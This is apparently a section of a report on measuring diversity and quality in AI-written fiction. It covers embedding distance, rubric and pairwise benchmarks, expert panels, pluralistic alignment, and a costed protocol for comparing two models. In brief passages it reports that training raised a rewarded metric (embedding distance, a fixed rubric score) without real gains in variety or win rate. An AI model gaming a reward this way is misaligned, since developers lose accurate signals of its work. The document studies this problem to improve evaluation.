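|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 0.135 | 98.3% | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Weighted DPO | 0.236 | 1.7% | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| DivLM | 0.226 | 98.5% | 4.0 | 3.9 |

An evaluator who looked only at embedding distance would have chosen the model that almost never finished a story. People rated its sets barely more diverse than DQO's. The researchers suggest that readers may be reluctant to call a set diverse when its stories are poor. (The poor result may reflect this particular training run, since Chung and colleagues got much better stories from their method.)

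Embedding distance is also a risky training target. When the researchers rewarded it directly during reinforcement learning, the distance rose from 0.174 to 0.230, but the stories became less varied in tone and in their balance of description, action and dialogue.

A quality floor is a better safeguard than a combined score. The evaluator first removes stories that are unfinished, incoherent or off the prompt, then measures variety among the rest. The floor shouldn't depend on whether a majority likes the story, because most readers in the three-group example don't care for the experimental one. It is fairer to ask judges whether a story is competent and follows the prompt than whether they enjoyed it.

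Automatic scores may not be accurate enough to apply the floor. *Beyond Surface Alignment* used *NoveltyBench* prompts to compare an ordinary post-trained model with BACo, a method that changes how text is generated to make it more varied. An automatic judge scored their quality almost equally, at 5.93 and 5.85. Four expert annotators rated the ordinary model 2.83 and BACo 4.04, a large improvement that the automatic scores did not show.

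Judges comparing sets of responses need a precise question, because "Which set is better?" could mean the set with the best story, the highest average quality or the widest range. *RISE-RL* (2026) uses an AI judge to compare two sets of six responses, with instructions to ignore the quality of the best response and any similarity that the prompt requires. Those instructions suit a test of how differently a model can tell a fixed story. A test of plot variety should instead instruct the judge to consider similarity between plots wherever the prompt leaves the plot open.

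### What a rubric rewards

A rubric can give two very different stories the same high mark and show why a story scored badly. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the first version of a creative-writing benchmark, in which models wrote stories of similar length around ten required elements and received an average mark from 0 to 10. In later versions, AI judges instead compare stories in pairs, and a formula similar to Bradley–Terry turns their verdicts into ratings.

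Other current benchmarks also use pairwise comparisons. Creative Writing v3 scores stories against a rubric and then calculates chess-style ratings. FictionBench uses only comparisons. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL*, each FictionBench test takes 20 prompts and two stories per prompt from each model, and GPT-5.2 judges each of the 40 pairs seven times. The repeats bring the total to 280 verdicts, but they reduce only the randomness in the judge's decisions. With 40 pairs, a 50% win rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, even if the judge is perfectly consistent.

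Rubric scores and pairwise comparisons can give very different impressions of the same models. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model scored 80.3 and 80.9 on the Lech Mazur benchmark, but on FictionBench they won 57.5% and 73.9% of comparisons with the model they started from. The tests used different prompts, so the scoring format may not be the only reason for the difference. The two versions also kept 73% and 93% of the starting model's entropy, which an evaluator couldn't have learned from either kind of score.

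A rubric is no longer useful for evaluating a model once the model has trained on it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* reports that, with a fixed rubric, the training reward rose nearly to its maximum, but the win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve. Developers should therefore keep the evaluation criteria separate from the training criteria.

The choice of criteria can also determine who wins. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) examined a 16-part rubric for Korean essays, on which AI models beat students overall. Two criteria, spelling conventions and a suitable register, accounted for 45% of the models' net lead. On creative content, students averaged 4.44 and the models between 0.56 and 2.78. The total scores hid this advantage, although creative content is the criterion that matters most for fiction. Readers also agreed less about creativity than about the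 formal criteria, which made it the hardest part to score reliably.

Some literary qualities are hard to put in a rubric. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested about 1,200 concepts by having one model label texts for a quality and a second model describe the quality from those labels. They then checked whether the description produced the same labels on new texts. Models could convey "joke ends with surprise", but concepts such as "comic voice" seemed likely to remain difficult even for much larger models. People agreed moderately or well on 76% of the concepts that models struggled with. An AI judge may therefore fail to apply a rubric line that human readers understand.

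AI judges can also impose a shared taste. *Rubric Curriculum RL* uses three leading models to judge its Creative Writing v3 results, which helps if one judge has an odd preference. But if all three prefer neat endings, they will all mark down stories with open endings. Adding more judges with the same preference makes the average more precise without removing the bias. *UniCreative* reduces one form of uniformity by having its judge write new criteria for each prompt, such as atmosphere for a scary story and warmth for a greeting card. The same judge still writes all the criteria, so human readers should check whether it marks down particular kinds of story.

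### Panels and editors

Creativity researchers have long had panels of people judge work without a detailed rubric. In the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out in 1982, people with experience in a field rate creative work independently. They use their own sense of what is creative and rate the pieces relative to one another, with each judge seeing them in a different random order. They rate technical quality separately. The researcher then checks whether the judges agree well enough to trust their average rating.

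The number of judges needed depends on how reliable one judge is. If a single judge's scores have reliability r, the average of n judges has reliability

n × r / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Reaching 0.7 takes four judges when r = 0.4 and 13 when r = 0.16, the earlier estimate for creativity in Persian literary texts. A panel of three can therefore be adequate for some qualities and far too small for others.

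Averaging a panel's scores hides disagreement, just as fitting a single score to votes does, so the evaluator should publish the spread next to the average. The experiment with MFA writers showed that experts also differ from general readers, so a developer can't use an expert panel to learn what the public will enjoy.

Surge AI has expert writers judge its Hemingway-bench because quick votes can miss errors in long stories. Its example is a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. Careful experts are more likely to catch such errors, but if they see only one story per model, they can't tell whether the model sets every story in a diner.

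Expert edits give more detail than a score. Suppose an editor changes "a wave of loneliness crashed over the bear" to "the bear ate alone". The edit shows which words failed, and the two versions form a preference pair with the same plot and characters. Chakrabarty's group built a writing-quality reward model from professional writers' edits, and *CreativeInstruct* (2026) uses it as one of its quality measures.

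The amount of editing a story receives is a poor measure of its value, though. An editor may change half of a promising experimental story and only a few words of a competent, dull one. Repairing sentences is easier than replacing a weak premise. An editor who receives sixteen seal stories one at a time could improve all of them without noticing that they share a plot. Edits are most useful for comparing prose after another test has shown that the plots vary.

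### Finding out what different readers want

Splitting a ranking by audience can explain a misleading overall result. In the three-group example, fans of the experimental story choose the varied model when it writes that story and the repetitive model when the varied model writes the sentimental one, so their votes split evenly. Votes from fans of the sentimental story also split evenly, with the choices reversed. The repetitive model's whole lead comes from the remaining 20% of readers, who choose it 83% of the time.

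The split makes the lead look much less impressive. Combining it with judgments of sets also shows that the varied model is better for people who ask more than once, which the split alone doesn't show. When readers compare sets of three, each of the two large groups chooses the varied model 83% of the time.

Some rankings are already split by prompt. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* describes a dataset of 128,287 comparisons that supports ranking models on individual prompts. These rankings can show that one model is better at sonnets and another at ghost stories. They don't separate readers who want different things from the same prompt, which requires recording who cast each vote.

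It also requires stories that differ in ways readers care about. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) at Meta showed how often this condition fails. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about everyday chatbot requests, such as help with a loss. Participants chose among answers selected to express different values, for example a religious reply and a secular one. Choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their answers matched the values of only 41% of people.

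Ordinary sampling rarely produces the missing options. In sets of four answers from one model, only 15% contained an answer with traditional values. The share rose to 60% when a model was asked to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

To see whether the change helps training, the researchers had an AI judge pick winners according to a chosen value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples beat the original model at expressing that value only about half the time, no better than chance. Models fine-tuned on the more varied candidates won about 70–90% of the time. Candidates from one model prompted for variety also worked better than ordinary samples from 21 models. Because the same AI judge chose the winners and scored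 the results, the experiment shows that the choice of candidates matters, but not how much human voters would gain.

The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons. An evaluator can therefore study both how people disagree about one prompt and what one person consistently prefers. The dataset is about values rather than literary style, but fiction has the same problem. If a model writes the familiar bear story 97% of the time, 89% of its four-story sets contain nothing else. An evaluator couldn't learn from any number of votes on those sets that 40% of readers want an experimental story.

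Candidates should differ in style but be similar in quality, or a vote for the better-written story will look like a vote for its style. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, gives each prompt four answers in deliberately distant styles and keeps the set only if AI judges score its average quality at least 7 out of 10. A developer could do the same with bear stories and human judges. Votes on these selected stories would help show what readers want, but the developer would still need ordinary samples to see what the model usually writes.

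### Three kinds of pluralism

A developer who wants a model to serve different tastes must also decide what that means. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to be pluralistic. One of them, Overton pluralism, is named after the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | A test with bear stories |
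|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the full range of reasonable answers | Ask for several premises in one reply and count how many of the kinds readers accept are there |
| Steerable | Follows a requested taste or viewpoint | Ask for an experimental story and have readers who like such stories judge it |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Collect many separate stories and compare the share of each kind with the population's |

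A model can pass one test and fail another. A repetitive model might write an excellent experimental story on request, but a reader who doesn't know to ask for one will never see it. Judging sets of responses comes closest to testing Overton pluralism, and ranking responses separately for each audience can test steerability if each request states that audience's taste. The *NoveltyBench* count doesn't fully test any of the three kinds of pluralism, because it has no target range of answers or target population.

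A common measure for distributional pluralism is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the mean KL divergence of the two sets of shares from their average. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. If the target is readers' first choices (40%, 40% and 20%), the varied model's distance is 0.13 and the repetitive model's is 0.78. The varied model's distance is above zero because it writes the familiar story a third of the time, more often than readers would choose it.

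Sorensen and colleagues used this measure on survey questions and found that post-training usually moved models away from human answers. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53. *VITAL* (2025) tests all three kinds of pluralism on health questions. Fiction is harder to test because no survey records how often people want each kind of bear story, so the developer first has to collect that data to use as a target.

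The researchers also propose jury benchmarks, which keep a separate score for each person and then combine the scores by a stated rule. The rule might maximise the average or protect the worst-served person. Others can recalculate the result with a different rule, which they can't do from a single published rating.

### A protocol for comparing two models

The following plan compares an old model with a new one on stories of about 500 words. It combines single votes with judgments of sets, since the two can disagree.

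1. Prompts. Choose 40 before generating anything, and keep them out of training. Include some that leave the plot open and some that fix it, in the proportions that users send.
2. Samples. Collect 12 stories per prompt from each model, in separate conversations and with the product's own settings. If users often ask for another version, run a second test within one conversation.
3. Judges. Recruit 40 readers from the intended audience and give each an anonymous number. All of them first judge the same ten pairs of deliberately different, well-written stories, which helps to identify groups with different tastes. Each reader then takes ten of the prompts. For each prompt, they choose between one story from each model, read two more from each, and choose the set with the story they would most like to keep. Randomise the order and hide the models' names.
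4. Quality floor. Two other readers check whether each story is complete, coherent and faithful to the prompt, and a third settles disagreements. Keep the failed stories in the comparisons, because users would receive them too.
5. Variety measure. Draw eight acceptable stories per prompt from each model, generating more if necessary. A reader who doesn't know which model wrote them labels the opening, main event and final mood. Calculate the effective number for each label and the share of the most common plot.
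6. Human baseline. Ask eight people to write one story each for ten of the prompts without AI help, then apply the same floor and labels. Compare equal numbers of human and AI stories.
7. Reporting rule. Before seeing the results, decide which figures to publish and what would count as an improvement. Publish the single-story win rate, the set win rate, the share of stories that pass the floor, and the variety measures separately, with results for each taste group.

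The comparisons, quality checks and labels for the two models take about 190 hours of reading at 250 words a minute, which costs $3,800 at $20 an hour. The human stories cost extra. A smaller team could halve the number of prompts, but should keep several stories per prompt, because it can't measure repetition across stories with only one.

When an evaluation compares models with people, both should write under the same conditions. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how far AI-written texts depart from what is typical on Earth, found that models' texts departed further than people's. But longer texts tend to score higher on it, and writing takes people far more effort, which gives models an advantage. Setting the same length for both removes part of that advantage. If the evaluation is for a tool aimed at individual novelists, each human writer should also produce several stories from the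 same prompt.

The 400 set comparisons give a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points if they are independent. Readers and prompts repeat, so the comparisons aren't fully independent, and the developer should estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both. Results for a small taste group will be much less certain. A group with 20% of the readers supplies only 80 comparisons, which gives a standard error of at least 5.6 points.

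If the old model wins the single votes and the new one wins the set votes, the developer should publish both results and choose between the models based on how people use the product. The single vote matters more for a greeting-card tool whose users nearly always accept the first answer. For a brainstorming tool, the new model should replace the old one as long as the share of stories passing the floor hasn't fallen by more than a limit fixed in advance, such as two percentage points.
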